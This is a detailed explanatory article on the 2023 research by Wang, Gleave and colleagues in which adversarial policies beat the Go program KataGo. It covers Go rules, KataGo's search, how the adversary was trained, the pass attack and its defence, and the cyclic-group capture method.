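# How cyclic-group adversarial policies beat the Go program KataGo

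## Go, KataGo and what it means to attack a player

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. David Wu released it in 2019, volunteers now donate the computing time to train newer versions, and many professional players study with it. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a Go program that wins most of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how it wins. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture. The attack depends on Go's rule for when stones are captured.

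### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first, and either player may pass instead of placing a stone. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group; diagonal contact does not count. An empty point directly next to any stone in the group is a liberty of the whole group. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) sets out the entire game in ten short rules, which Wang and colleagues used with one small change. Under these rules, after placing a stone, a player first removes any opposing stones without liberties, and then any of their own. So a stone placed where it has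 no liberties survives if it captures something.

Suppose two white stones are side by side in open space, at D4 and E4 (letters for columns, numbers for rows). Their six liberties are C4 and F4 at the ends, D5 and E5 above, and D3 and E3 below. Black must occupy all six to capture the stones. If Black has taken five and only F4 is empty, the white group is in *atari*, meaning it has one liberty left. If it is Black's turn, Black can play F4 to capture both stones and remove them from the board. If it is White's turn, White can play F4 to make a group of three stones, which has three liberties as long as F3, F5 and G4 are empty.

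Liberties are harder to count in large groups. An empty point that touches two stones of the same group counts only once. A stone with no empty point near it is safe for now if another stone in its group, perhaps on the far side of the board, still has a liberty. To count correctly, a player has to follow the group from stone to stone and add up the distinct empty points next to it.

An *eye* is an empty space that a group encloses completely. The opponent can capture a group with one eye by filling all the liberties outside and then playing the last stone inside the eye. This fails against a group with two eyes, because a stone filling either eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is empty. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently safe, a rule given in the British Go Association's *How to Play*. Players call such a group alive. They call a group dead when the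 opponent has cut it off and it can no longer make two eyes, even though it may stay on the board until the end of the game.

Often a black group and a white group enclose each other and neither has two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties. In the simplest case, with four liberties each, the player who moves first wins. With five against four, the group with five survives even if the other side moves first. A player who overestimates a group's liberties by one or two can therefore play elsewhere when the group needs a move.

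*Ko* is the rule against repetition. In certain shapes, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, each time restoring the previous position. The Tromp-Taylor rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so the player who just lost a stone must play elsewhere before recapturing. Good players use that move to make a threat that the opponent has to answer.

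Two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every stone of their own on the board and for every empty point that only their stones surround. White also receives a fixed bonus for moving second, called *komi*, which was 6.5 points in the games of Wang and colleagues. Human players normally agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The programs in these experiments did not do this. Every stone left on the board counted, except those inside areas where the other side's groups were safe whatever happened. This exception was the small change to the rules. When the players are unequal in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more *handicap stones* before White's first move.

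### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo's core is a neural network that takes a position as input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists the first version's inputs as the stones, the last five moves, the rules in force and a few hand-made features. One of these features marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. No feature marks four or more, so the network has to work out larger counts from the stones.

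The network is convolutional. Nearly all of its layers compute new values for a point from that point and its eight neighbours, so information about a distant stone must pass through many layers to reach it. Wu added a shortcut called global pooling. At two or three places in the network, and again near the outputs, it takes averages and maxima over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. These summaries contain how much of something is on the board but not where it is.

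Two outputs matter for play. The *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head* gives an estimated chance of winning. KataGo can play straight from the policy head, without looking ahead at all. Normally it runs a tree search first, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move *c* with the highest score:

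V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value, from the choosing player's viewpoint, of all positions examined so far beyond the move *c*. P(c) is the probability the policy head gives *c*, N(c) is the number of times the search has gone through *c*, and N is the sum of N(c) over all moves available at that point. When the walk leaves the tree, the search adds the new position, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages on the way back up. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of *visits*; one visit means no search. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits.

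As an invented example, suppose that after 100 passes move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.60, while move B has a probability of 0.02, 4 visits and an average value of 0.55. A scores 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 and B scores 0.55 + 0.04 = 0.59, so the next pass goes to A again. The search rarely visits a move that both heads rate poorly, and it takes many passes before the second term of the formula grows large enough to make the search examine it properly. If the value head is too optimistic about one position and too pessimistic about the next, the errors roughly cancel in the average V(c), but averaging doesn't remove an error that points the same way in every position of a branch.

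KataGo learned all this by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human game records. In each game both sides choose moves by search. Training then pushes the policy head towards the moves that the search favoured and the value head towards the game's result, and the improved network guides the search in the next batch of games. Wu's first main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Nearly all the positions the network trains on therefore come from games between two copies of KataGo.

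### How strong KataGo is

The main victim in Wang and colleagues' experiments is a 2022 KataGo network they call Latest. It was the strongest network with a reliable rating at the time. A few larger networks might have been up to 150 rating points stronger, but they had played too few rated games to tell. Latest had trained on about 57 million games, and Wang and colleagues estimate that its training would have taken a single V100 graphics processor at least 15,881 days.

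Ratings in Go use the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player wins about ten games out of eleven. The website goratings.org keeps such a list for professionals, and in 2022 the top human stood at 3845. Latest has no place on that list, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate one through a chain of other programs:

- They began with ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook that had won 20 games out of 20 against four professionals from the world's top 30 while using 80,000 visits. They assumed that it would beat the strongest human at least nine times in ten, which puts it at 4245 or more, and at 4395 in its final version.
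- KataGo's original network was about as strong as that final version at equal visits, so it gets 4395 as well when it uses 80,000.
- Latest without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against the original network at 1,600 visits, a gap of some 823 points. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 more.

Subtracting both gaps leaves Latest without search at about 2738, the level of a weak professional. The paper's main text rates the bare policy network higher, as "competitive with top professionals", but the calculation is in the appendix. Search raises the estimate to about 3063 with 8 visits, good enough for the world's top 500, and to about 4500 with 512 visits, more than 600 points above the best human. Wang and colleagues call Latest superhuman at 128 visits or more.

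These figures are rough. Wang and colleagues point out that a 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%, and most of the links in the chain are games between programs. The calculation also assumes that rating differences add up, so that if A is 800 points above B and B is 800 above C, A is 1,600 above C. Still, the estimates put KataGo with a moderate search well above any human, and nobody in the field seems to dispute that it is stronger in ordinary play.

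A match in July 2026 gives a more recent and more direct comparison. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, met KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values at roughly 18 points. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he resigned the first game on July 17, won the second by 4.5 points on July 19 and won the third by 11.5 points on July 21. The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Before the match Shin said that winning an even game against AI was "currently impossible", and afterwards he told The Korea Times that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently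 even with two stones. The best human player therefore needed a handicap and months of preparation to win two games out of three, presumably against a much newer network than Latest.

### Adversarial policies and exploitability

Shin won by playing Go very well, but an *adversarial policy* wins in another way. A *policy* is a rule that picks a move in every position, and an adversarial one is trained to beat one particular player, the *victim*, using only legal moves. The victim's network does not change in response to its losses. Wang and colleagues took this set-up from Gleave and others (2020), who attacked much weaker programs in simulated robotics. Wang and colleagues' attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

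Wang and colleagues' adversary can only make legal moves, placing a stone or passing as any opponent could, whereas in most earlier attacks on game-playing networks the attacker tampers with the input. Lan and colleagues (2022), for example, made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and that an attacker able to dictate moves has easier ways to win.

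How vulnerable a player is to such an opponent has an exact measure, *exploitability*. Imagine the best possible opponent against one fixed victim, one that always picks whatever works best against that victim's habits. Game theorists call this the *best response*. Exploitability is the amount by which its expected result exceeds the value of the game, meaning the result between two perfect players. In Go with a komi of 6.5 there are no ties, so if the players draw colours by lot, each of two perfect players wins half the games. Then

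exploitability = (win rate of the best response) − ½

and it runs from 0, for a player that nobody can beat more than half the time, to ½, for one that the right opponent always beats.

Nobody can compute KataGo's exploitability, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for an exact search for the best response. Researchers can instead train an adversary and count its wins. If it wins 90 games out of 100, the victim's exploitability is at least about 0.4, give or take the sampling error of 100 games. This is only a lower bound, because the best response by definition does at least as well as this adversary and may well do better. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, because even if one adversary loses every game, another that nobody has trained yet may win them all.

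No program plays Go perfectly, so KataGo was certain to be exploitable to some degree. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could find a weakness with a reasonable amount of computing. A high win rate alone would not show this, because someone could train KataGo for longer, or give it more visits, and beat the old version by playing better. So they also tracked how much computing the adversary used in training and in play, and they looked for a loop in the results, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. Such a loop is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness and is not a strong player in general.

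The adversaries trained by Wang and colleagues beat versions of KataGo that beat professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversaries. There were reasons to expect no such loop at KataGo's level. In an idealised form, self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and millions of practice games should expose and remove any weakness that is easy to find. Self-play can go round in circles in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where no move beats both of the others, but Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) had argued that real games such as Go get more transitive as the players get stronger. An Elo scale cannot represent a loop, because it ranks players by giving each a single number. The estimate of 4500 therefore describes how Latest fares against opponents who are trying to play good Go.

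## How the adversary was trained

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as Wu had trained KataGo. It started with random moves and learned from the games it played. But its opponent in those games was KataGo, whereas KataGo had trained against copies of itself.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker has what Wang and colleagues call *gray-box* access, which means it can see KataGo's outputs for any position but not the network's weights, the millions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program, even a commercial one, has roughly this much access. The researchers could have used KataGo's weights, which are public, but they chose the harder setting. Their method should therefore also work against a program with secret weights, as long as the program outputs its move probabilities.

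Because the victim never changes, an attacker can lose hundreds of thousands of games while looking for a trick, and any trick it finds will keep working. The same is true of any released program until its developers update it.

The method also needs older, weaker versions of the victim to practise on. These were easy to get because the KataGo project publishes its whole training history. An attacker would have to find another way to start training against a program with only one published version.

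### Learning from games against KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with a procedure they call *victim-play*, which follows the same cycle as self-play but trains only on positions where it was the adversary's turn. If the adversary also trained on KataGo's moves, it would learn to imitate KataGo, and even a perfect imitation would win only half of its games against KataGo.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Starting from KataGo's weights would break the gray-box rule, and the researchers also hoped that a random start would lead the adversary to explore odd strategies instead of becoming a stronger Go player. But a random network loses practically every game against a good one, and the value head learns little when all the results are the same. KataGo's training code reduces this problem by training the network to predict several things besides the winner,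 such as the opponent's next move and who will own each point at the end, which it can learn from lost games too.

The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks and 96 channels. A block is a group of convolutional layers. Each layer computes grids of numbers called channels, with one number for each point on the board. Latest has 40 blocks and 256 channels. One evaluation takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations in the adversary's network and 33.4 billion in Latest, about 48 times as many. KataGo used networks as small as the adversary's only in the first day or two of its training.

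Most other settings are close to KataGo's own. The adversary uses 600 visits per move in training and plays on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with 35% of games on the full-sized board. The researchers switched off features that make KataGo a versatile teaching tool but don't help an attack, such as handicap games and a varying komi.

### Searching with a model of the victim

KataGo's search assumes that the opponent would choose moves the way KataGo does. That makes sense in self-play, but an adversary that searched this way would overlook the moves it most needs to find. Suppose, for example, that the adversary can set a trap with one correct answer, and that it loses if the victim finds the answer and wins otherwise. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the correct answer and rates the trap as worthless. But if KataGo's policy head gives that answer a probability of only 3%, the trap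 works 97% of the time against KataGo without search.

Wang and colleagues therefore put KataGo's own network into the adversary's search, and they call the result adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. Where it is the adversary's turn, the walk down the tree still takes the move *c* with the highest score:

V′(c) + α × P(c) × √N′ / (1 + N′(c))

This is the formula from KataGo's search, except that P(c) now comes from the adversary's policy head. The constant α controls how much the search explores. On the victim's turns, the search instead gives the position to KataGo's network and picks a move at random according to the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gives a move a probability of 0.7, the search follows that move about 70% of the time.

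The primes mean that the search leaves out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. N′(c) is the number of remaining positions examined beyond *c*, N′ is the sum of N′(c) over all available moves, and V′(c) is the average value of the positions counted in N′(c). The adversary trained only on its own turns, so its value head never learned to evaluate positions on the victim's turns, which is presumably why the researchers leave them out. After the last pass of the search, the adversary picks a move at random, favoring moves with a higher N′(c).

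Timbers and others (2020) had already applied the basic idea when they trained programs to exploit a fixed opponent by using the opponent's policy inside the search. Wang and colleagues say that their method is not a conceptual breakthrough, and that the results are striking largely because the attack is so simple.

The search has several versions. The one described above is A-MCTS-S, where the S stands for "sample". It takes little compute because each simulated KataGo move requires one evaluation of the network. A variant called A-MCTS-S++ averages KataGo's policy over the rotations and reflections of the board. This makes its predictions of KataGo's moves more accurate, because KataGo does the same averaging by default.

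Both versions still model a KataGo that does not search. The real KataGo may examine thousands of positions before it moves, and it may notice a trap that its policy head misses. A-MCTS-R, the recursive version, runs a complete search for the victim each time the walk reaches one of the victim's turns. If that search uses as many visits as the real victim, the model is accurate except for the randomness in the search. But it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Against a victim with a million visits, an adversary with 600 would need some 600 million visits per move. Wang and colleagues included A-MCTS-R mainly to see how much an accurate model could help. They also propose training a copy of KataGo's network to predict the victim's moves, which takes less computation but requires access to the weights.

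The recursive search does seem to help. In 50 games against a victim with a million visits, the adversary won 41 using A-MCTS-S++. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, found that in five of the nine losses the adversary had trapped the cyclic group and then made a mistake that let it escape. In each of these games, Pelrine took the last position in which the adversary could still force a win and tried the recursive search there. The number of simulated victim visits that it needed to find a correct move varied widely:

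| Simulated victim visits | Positions solved, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

If the adversary had gone on to win all five games, its win rate would have risen from 82% to 92%. But the test favours the recursive search, because it covers only positions where the search that used less compute had failed. Full games are better evidence. Against a victim with 8,192 visits, a weaker version of the adversary tended to win more often as the number of simulated visits increased, although the trend was uneven with only 48 games per setting. Simulating even 100 visits adds only about 60,000 visits per move, which is little when the victim uses a million.

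Wang and colleagues found that more search by the adversary helps only up to a point, and that the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. This is possibly because the low-compute search assumes that KataGo does not search, so a longer plan depends on more replies that the real KataGo may not play.

### The pass attack

The adversary still needed opponents it could sometimes beat, so the researchers used a *curriculum*, in which it first played an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one once it won more than half of its games. The first curriculum had six stages, and KataGo played without search in all of them. It began with checkpoint 127, the strongest of KataGo's 20-block networks, and ended with Latest.

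A program with random weights could make progress against checkpoint 127 because, without search, that network lost every game against a script that played random legal moves and then passed as soon as passing would win. The adversary learned to exploit the same weakness. It takes a small corner of the board, leaves the rest to KataGo and scatters some weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets no points for the empty part of its much larger area, because the adversary's stones are still in it.

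The best version of this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against Latest without search. Training it took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 GPU, which is 0.13% of the computing used to train Latest.

Wang and colleagues looked at 250 games to find out why KataGo passes. It lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move on the board, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about two points, so a network could learn to predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that KataGo had rarely met such positions in self-play.

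### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players objected that KataGo had actually won these games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum named after the paper's first version, several commenters pointed out that human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead and counted a large win for KataGo. KataGo lost only because of the automatic scoring. One commenter compared the result to inventing a rule that five stones in a row win and then beating KataGo under it.

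Some critics claimed more specifically that KataGo had trained under different rules from those used in the test. In its training games, players did not have to capture stones inside an area that was already safe. If this exception covered the scattered stones, KataGo was right to pass under its training rules, but the researchers scored the game under different ones.

A co-author of the paper replied in the thread that the test used one of the rule sets from KataGo's training. The exception applies only if the groups around the area would be safe even if their owner never moved again, and KataGo's groups in the sample games would not have been. KataGo would have lost those games under every version of area scoring it has supported. Its network also receives the rules in force as an input. A commenter who had blamed the rules withdrew the claim after checking the definition.

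KataGo also has an optional setting that makes it pass early as a courtesy to human opponents, and some readers suspected that this was the cause. Wang and colleagues say in a later version of the paper that they had turned the setting off.

It is less clear how much KataGo's network could have learned about these rules. Wu told the researchers that games under the test's rules made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details such as ko. One of the researchers argued in the thread that KataGo's network trains to imitate its search, so if the search avoids a losing pass, training pushes the network to avoid it too. A commenter answered that dangerous passes might still have been too rare for the network to learn from, which is compatible with that argument.

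The better objection to the pass attack is that a little search stops it. If KataGo examines what happens when both players pass, it immediately finds that it loses, and the paper's author agreed that more search solves the problem. The first version of the paper had nevertheless reported a 54% win rate against Latest with 64 visits. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, KataGo's creator tried to reproduce the result and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes.

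The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play, and the results largely support him. With A-MCTS-S, the adversary won only 15.3% of its games against Latest at 8 visits. With the recursive search, it won 87.8% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The pass attack therefore exploits a real error in KataGo's network under rules it had trained on, but hardly anyone using KataGo with a normal amount of search would see it.

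### The pass-alive defence

To see whether KataGo had other weaknesses, Wang and colleagues blocked the pass attack with a hand-written rule. A group is *pass-alive* if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes on every turn, and the area that such groups securely enclose is pass-alive territory. The rule forbids the victim to pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. It also forbids the victim to play inside that territory, because a victim that can't pass might otherwise fill its own liberties there until it loses a safe group.

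The pass adversary lost all 1,600 test games against Latest with this defence, which confirms that it had been relying on KataGo's passes to win. The researchers used the defence in training because they wanted to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack", according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project website of FAR AI, a research organisation where several of them worked.

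The defence creates a new weakness. In a *seki*, a black and a white group share their last liberties, and whoever plays on one of them loses stones, so both players leave them alone. But a player who is not allowed to pass may have no other move left. In one example, Latest with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, but with the defence it has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network. The adversary set up one seki after another and beat Latest with the defence, but lost to Latest without it.

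The same problem does not undermine the cyclic attack. Its adversary also trained against defended victims, but it beats Latest without the defence just as reliably, winning 973 of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits.

### The curriculum that led to the cyclic attack

For the next adversary, the researchers again started with random weights, but now every victim had the pass-alive defence. Checkpoint 127 no longer lost to random moves, so the curriculum had to begin with a much weaker network. Checkpoint 39 is the same size as the adversary's network and had trained on only 6.6 million positions, compared with 2.9 billion for Latest. From there the adversary went through 28 steps:

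| Steps | Victim | Victim's visits | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Checkpoints 39, 49 and 63 (6 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 4–6 | Checkpoints 79, 99 and 127 (10, 15 and 20 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 7–10 | Checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469 (40 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | Latest | 1 | 50% |
| 12–28 | Latest | from 2 to 131,072 | 75% |

In the first eleven steps, the adversary plays against increasingly strong networks that don't use search. After that, the victim's network stays the same and its number of visits roughly doubles at each step, so the adversary never has to go straight from a victim without search to one that examines thousands of positions. A trick that works at 64 visits probably still works some of the time at 128, and the adversary learns from those wins which versions of the trick work against more search.

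The adversary learned only from the play and results of its games, and nothing in the training rewarded it for capturing cyclic groups. It tried other tactics before the cyclic attack became its main method about halfway through the run. Wang and colleagues did not know that Go programs misjudge cyclic groups until after they had trained the adversary.

The adversary also specialises against its current victim. While the pass adversary was training against Latest, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell from more than 90% to about 22%, although checkpoint 127 is the weaker player. When the researchers trained separate adversaries against the two networks, each did better against the network it had trained on. If the adversaries had simply been getting better at Go, both would have won more often against the weaker network.

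### What the training cost

The cyclic adversary played about 1.01 million training games. Wang and colleagues used several kinds of graphics processor and put the total computation at 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100. This is 14% of the 15,881 GPU-days they estimate for training Latest.

The figure for Latest is meant as a minimum. KataGo's documentation gives 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier training run that produced 1.23 billion positions. The researchers scaled this up to the 2.9 billion positions behind Latest, assuming that each later position took at least as much compute because KataGo was by then using larger networks and more search. They note that this assumption could be wrong because KataGo reuses stored results from earlier evaluations, which may have saved more compute in the later games. If the assumption holds, the adversary's true share is 14% or less.

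Measured in games, the share is under 2%. The gap comes from the last steps of the curriculum, because the cost of a game rises in proportion to the victim's visits. Much of the money, so to speak, went into making KataGo think. Three stages of the run show how the win rate grew against the defended Latest with 4,096 visits:

| V100 GPU-days | Share of the computing for Latest | Adversary's win rate |
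|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

Nearly half of the compute therefore added less than two percentage points against this victim. The researchers used it to train against victims with far more search. An attacker who only wanted to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits could have stopped at 7.6%, although that is still about sixty times the compute used for the pass attack.

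### How the paper changed

The paper went through four versions, and its claims became much stronger. The first, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), contained only the pass attack. It reported that the adversary was trained with 0.3% as much compute as KataGo, but this figure was based on the number of training steps and ignored differences in network size. The later estimate of 0.13% is based on GPU-days.

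Version 2 of the paper introduced the cyclic adversary. The first form of this adversary trained against victims with up to 256 visits and won 72.6% of 548 games against the defended Latest with 2,048 visits. After longer training, it won 18 of 25 games against Latest with ten million visits. Wang and colleagues also added a detailed account of the rules and repeated their tests of the pass attack. A commenter in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* saw KataGo make "a very serious blunder" in one of the new games and thought that this answered the complaint about winning on a technicality.

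Version 2 also gave a higher estimate of the strength of the program that Timbers and others had exploited. The first version had argued that this program must have been much weaker than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. After corresponding with Timbers and others, Wang and colleagues accepted that the two programs were comparable in strength. They estimated that the exploited program played somewhere between the level of the world's 300 best humans and slightly above the very best. This weakened their claim to have attacked a far stronger player than anyone had before.

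In version 3 the researchers switched to the stronger adversary for their main results and reported that one of them had learned to carry out the cyclic attack by hand. Version 4, released after the machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2023, added an analysis of KataGo's network and the KataGo team's attempt to fix the weakness by retraining. The original cyclic adversary rarely beat the retrained networks, but after further training it won 47% of its games against one of them at 4,096 visits.

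## How the attack unfolds on the board

The finished cyclic adversary wins in much the same way every time. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and then used it himself. Wang and colleagues divide the method into four tasks. The attacker sets up an inside group and lures the victim into surrounding it, then surrounds the resulting ring, and makes the capture certain before the victim defends. Throughout, the attacker must also secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

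### The four tasks

An invented position illustrates the tasks. White, the adversary, has a two-by-two block of stones at F6, G6, F7 and G7. KataGo, playing Black, has surrounded it with 20 stones along the sides of a six-by-six square with corners at D4, J4, J9 and D9 (Go coordinates skip the letter I). Each black stone touches the next, so they form a cyclic group. The white block is the inside group, and 12 empty points lie between it and the ring.

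The inside group gives KataGo a reason to build the ring and stops it from using the space inside for eyes. If KataGo captured this group, its ring would enclose 16 empty points, more than enough for two eyes, and White could never capture the ring. The inside group therefore has to stay on the board until White captures the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer with a recipe for the attack, recommends a group with barely enough room to live, but the adversary often uses one that a good player would call dead.

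KataGo may be right to close the ring. In one of his own games, Pelrine arranged the stones so that filling the gap was KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake comes later, when it plays elsewhere although the ring needs a defensive move.

White surrounds the ring so that it can't connect to other black stones. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a light encirclement is enough. The outer stones don't need two eyes as long as they block the way out. White can even begin the encirclement with stones that looked dead in an area KataGo controls.

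The ring in the example has 36 liberties, 24 outside and 12 inside, so White might need dozens of moves to remove it. But the capture becomes certain much earlier, when Black can no longer break out, capture the stones that hold the ring in, or make two eyes. Before that point, one good reply may save the ring, but KataGo tends to play the small, slightly slack moves that Go programs play when far ahead. White has to answer the threats in some of these moves but can ignore many of the others.

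Under area scoring, KataGo loses a point for each captured stone and the adversary usually gains the emptied point, so capturing 50 stones changes the score by about 100 points. In three sample games in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, the adversary captured 68, 56 and 51 stones in total, respectively. But an attacker who gives away too much of the board can capture the ring and still lose. This happened in the one game that Pelrine lost out of 15 against a strong bot on the KGS server, according to FAR AI's *Human games*.

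### A typical game

FAR AI's *Game analysis* includes a game that Pelrine, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, annotated as typical. KataGo played Black, using Latest with the pass-alive defence and 1,600 visits, far more than it needs to be superhuman in ordinary play. The adversary played White with 600 visits. It was an earlier version, trained for 498 million steps compared with 545 million for the finished adversary.

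White played poorly from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%, which was reasonable because a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage from that position.

On move 20, White began to make a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. The square was dead by normal standards. Pelrine saw the adversary do this consistently. Elsewhere, White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge. Moves this low take a little territory along the sides but leave the centre to the opponent, and KataGo came to dominate it. Wang and colleagues suspect that this dominance helps the attack, because a player who is strong in an area can usually ignore several moves there safely.

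Strange moves alone do not beat KataGo. The researchers wrote simple scripts that played random moves, filled the board from the edge inwards or mirrored KataGo's moves. These scripts won almost no games against Latest with the defence, even when KataGo did not search.

Starting on move 74, White used its apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left, which took more than a hundred moves, counting both sides. KataGo's stones there became an isolated group that formed a nearly complete ring, with a small white group inside it and other white stones around it. The ring was one stone short of closing, but its stones still formed a single group under the rules, so White could capture them all at once. Wang and colleagues give this position as an example of KataGo misjudging a nearly complete ring as well as a complete one.

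KataGo lost the game on move 189. The researchers attribute this move to the adversary at one point in their written analysis, but KataGo played Black, and Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so the move must have been KataGo's. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. In the researchers' diagram, the letter A marks one move that would have saved it. They add that there were other straightforward ways to save the ring, and that any human of KataGo's normal strength would have found them trivial.

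They think even someone who had played for a few months or less might have found one. White's stones surrounded the group, so a beginner could see the danger without calculating the whole fight. In other games, KataGo's ring escaped by connecting to another black group or by capturing some of the surrounding stones, and beginners learn both techniques early. KataGo was also far enough ahead to play a cautious move even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

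After move 189 the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

### Moves to capture

KataGo's last chance to save its ring comes just before the capture in some games and many moves earlier in others. The researchers measure this gap as *moves to capture*, the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of its group. They count along the fastest sequence that captures the group and add any delaying moves KataGo played. A delaying move is typically a threat that the adversary has to answer but that doesn't change the outcome.

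A trap is harder for a search to detect when the capture takes more moves. The value head may still rate KataGo's position as winning while the ring is on the board, so the search may have to continue all the way to the capture before it reaches a position where the loss is obvious. Each extra move adds more continuations to examine.

Wang and colleagues compared 25 randomly chosen wins in each of two settings, replacing one game that had an abnormally complicated ko fight:

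| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Mean moves to capture | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version (498 million steps) | 1,600 | 6.36 | 2.87 |
| Finished version (545 million steps) | 10 million | 8.36 | 2.69 |

If the settings did not really differ, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. In the first setting, six of the 25 games had three moves to capture, while in the second no game had fewer than five. The researchers think the adversary learned to prefer longer traps when it trained against victims with more search.

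But the two settings differ in both the adversary and the amount of search, and the sample contains only games the adversary won. A victim with ten million visits may avoid the short traps and lose only to the long ones, which would raise the average even if the adversary had learned nothing new. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the effect cannot be substantial, because the adversary still won about three quarters of its games.

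That conclusion seems hasty. If KataGo with more search had escaped all six three-move traps and lost the other 19 games, the mean for those 19 would be 7.42, slightly more than halfway from 6.36 to 8.36. This is an extreme case, but it shows that selection could explain a good part of the difference. The adversary's development during training is further evidence that it did learn to set longer traps.

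### How the adversary arrived at rings

To follow how the attack developed, Wang and colleagues sampled the adversary at intervals of roughly 10% of its training run. For each sample, they picked five games against each of four victims, all with the pass-alive defence. Three of the victims played without search (checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest), and the fourth was Latest with 4,096 visits. Their Go expert looked for patterns in how the adversary won and lost. In all the wins he analysed, the victim had misjudged a key capture, not just played too cautiously.

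Early in training, the adversary often beat checkpoint 39 but improved only slowly against the stronger victims. The expert could not find a consistent strategy in these games. The adversary captured groups in many kinds of position, usually groups that could be captured in a few moves, which suggests that KataGo's early networks often misjudge liberties when playing without search.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, and its method was recognisable. It lured the victim into making a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with kos and single stones of its own in atari. The group was a ring less than half the time.

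The decisive mistake was often a move that looked safe. The victim filled one of the last two liberties of two of its groups to keep them connected. This left the combined group with a single liberty, which the adversary filled to capture the group. In one such game, Latest should have given up some stones at the bottom of the board to secure its main group. Instead, it made a move that left its entire right side open to capture on White's next turn. White did not capture immediately, and the players exchanged a few moves on the left, but Latest still did not defend.

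This method failed almost completely against Latest with 4,096 visits. The victim could usually save its group until the moment of capture, so searching a move or two ahead was enough to find the danger.

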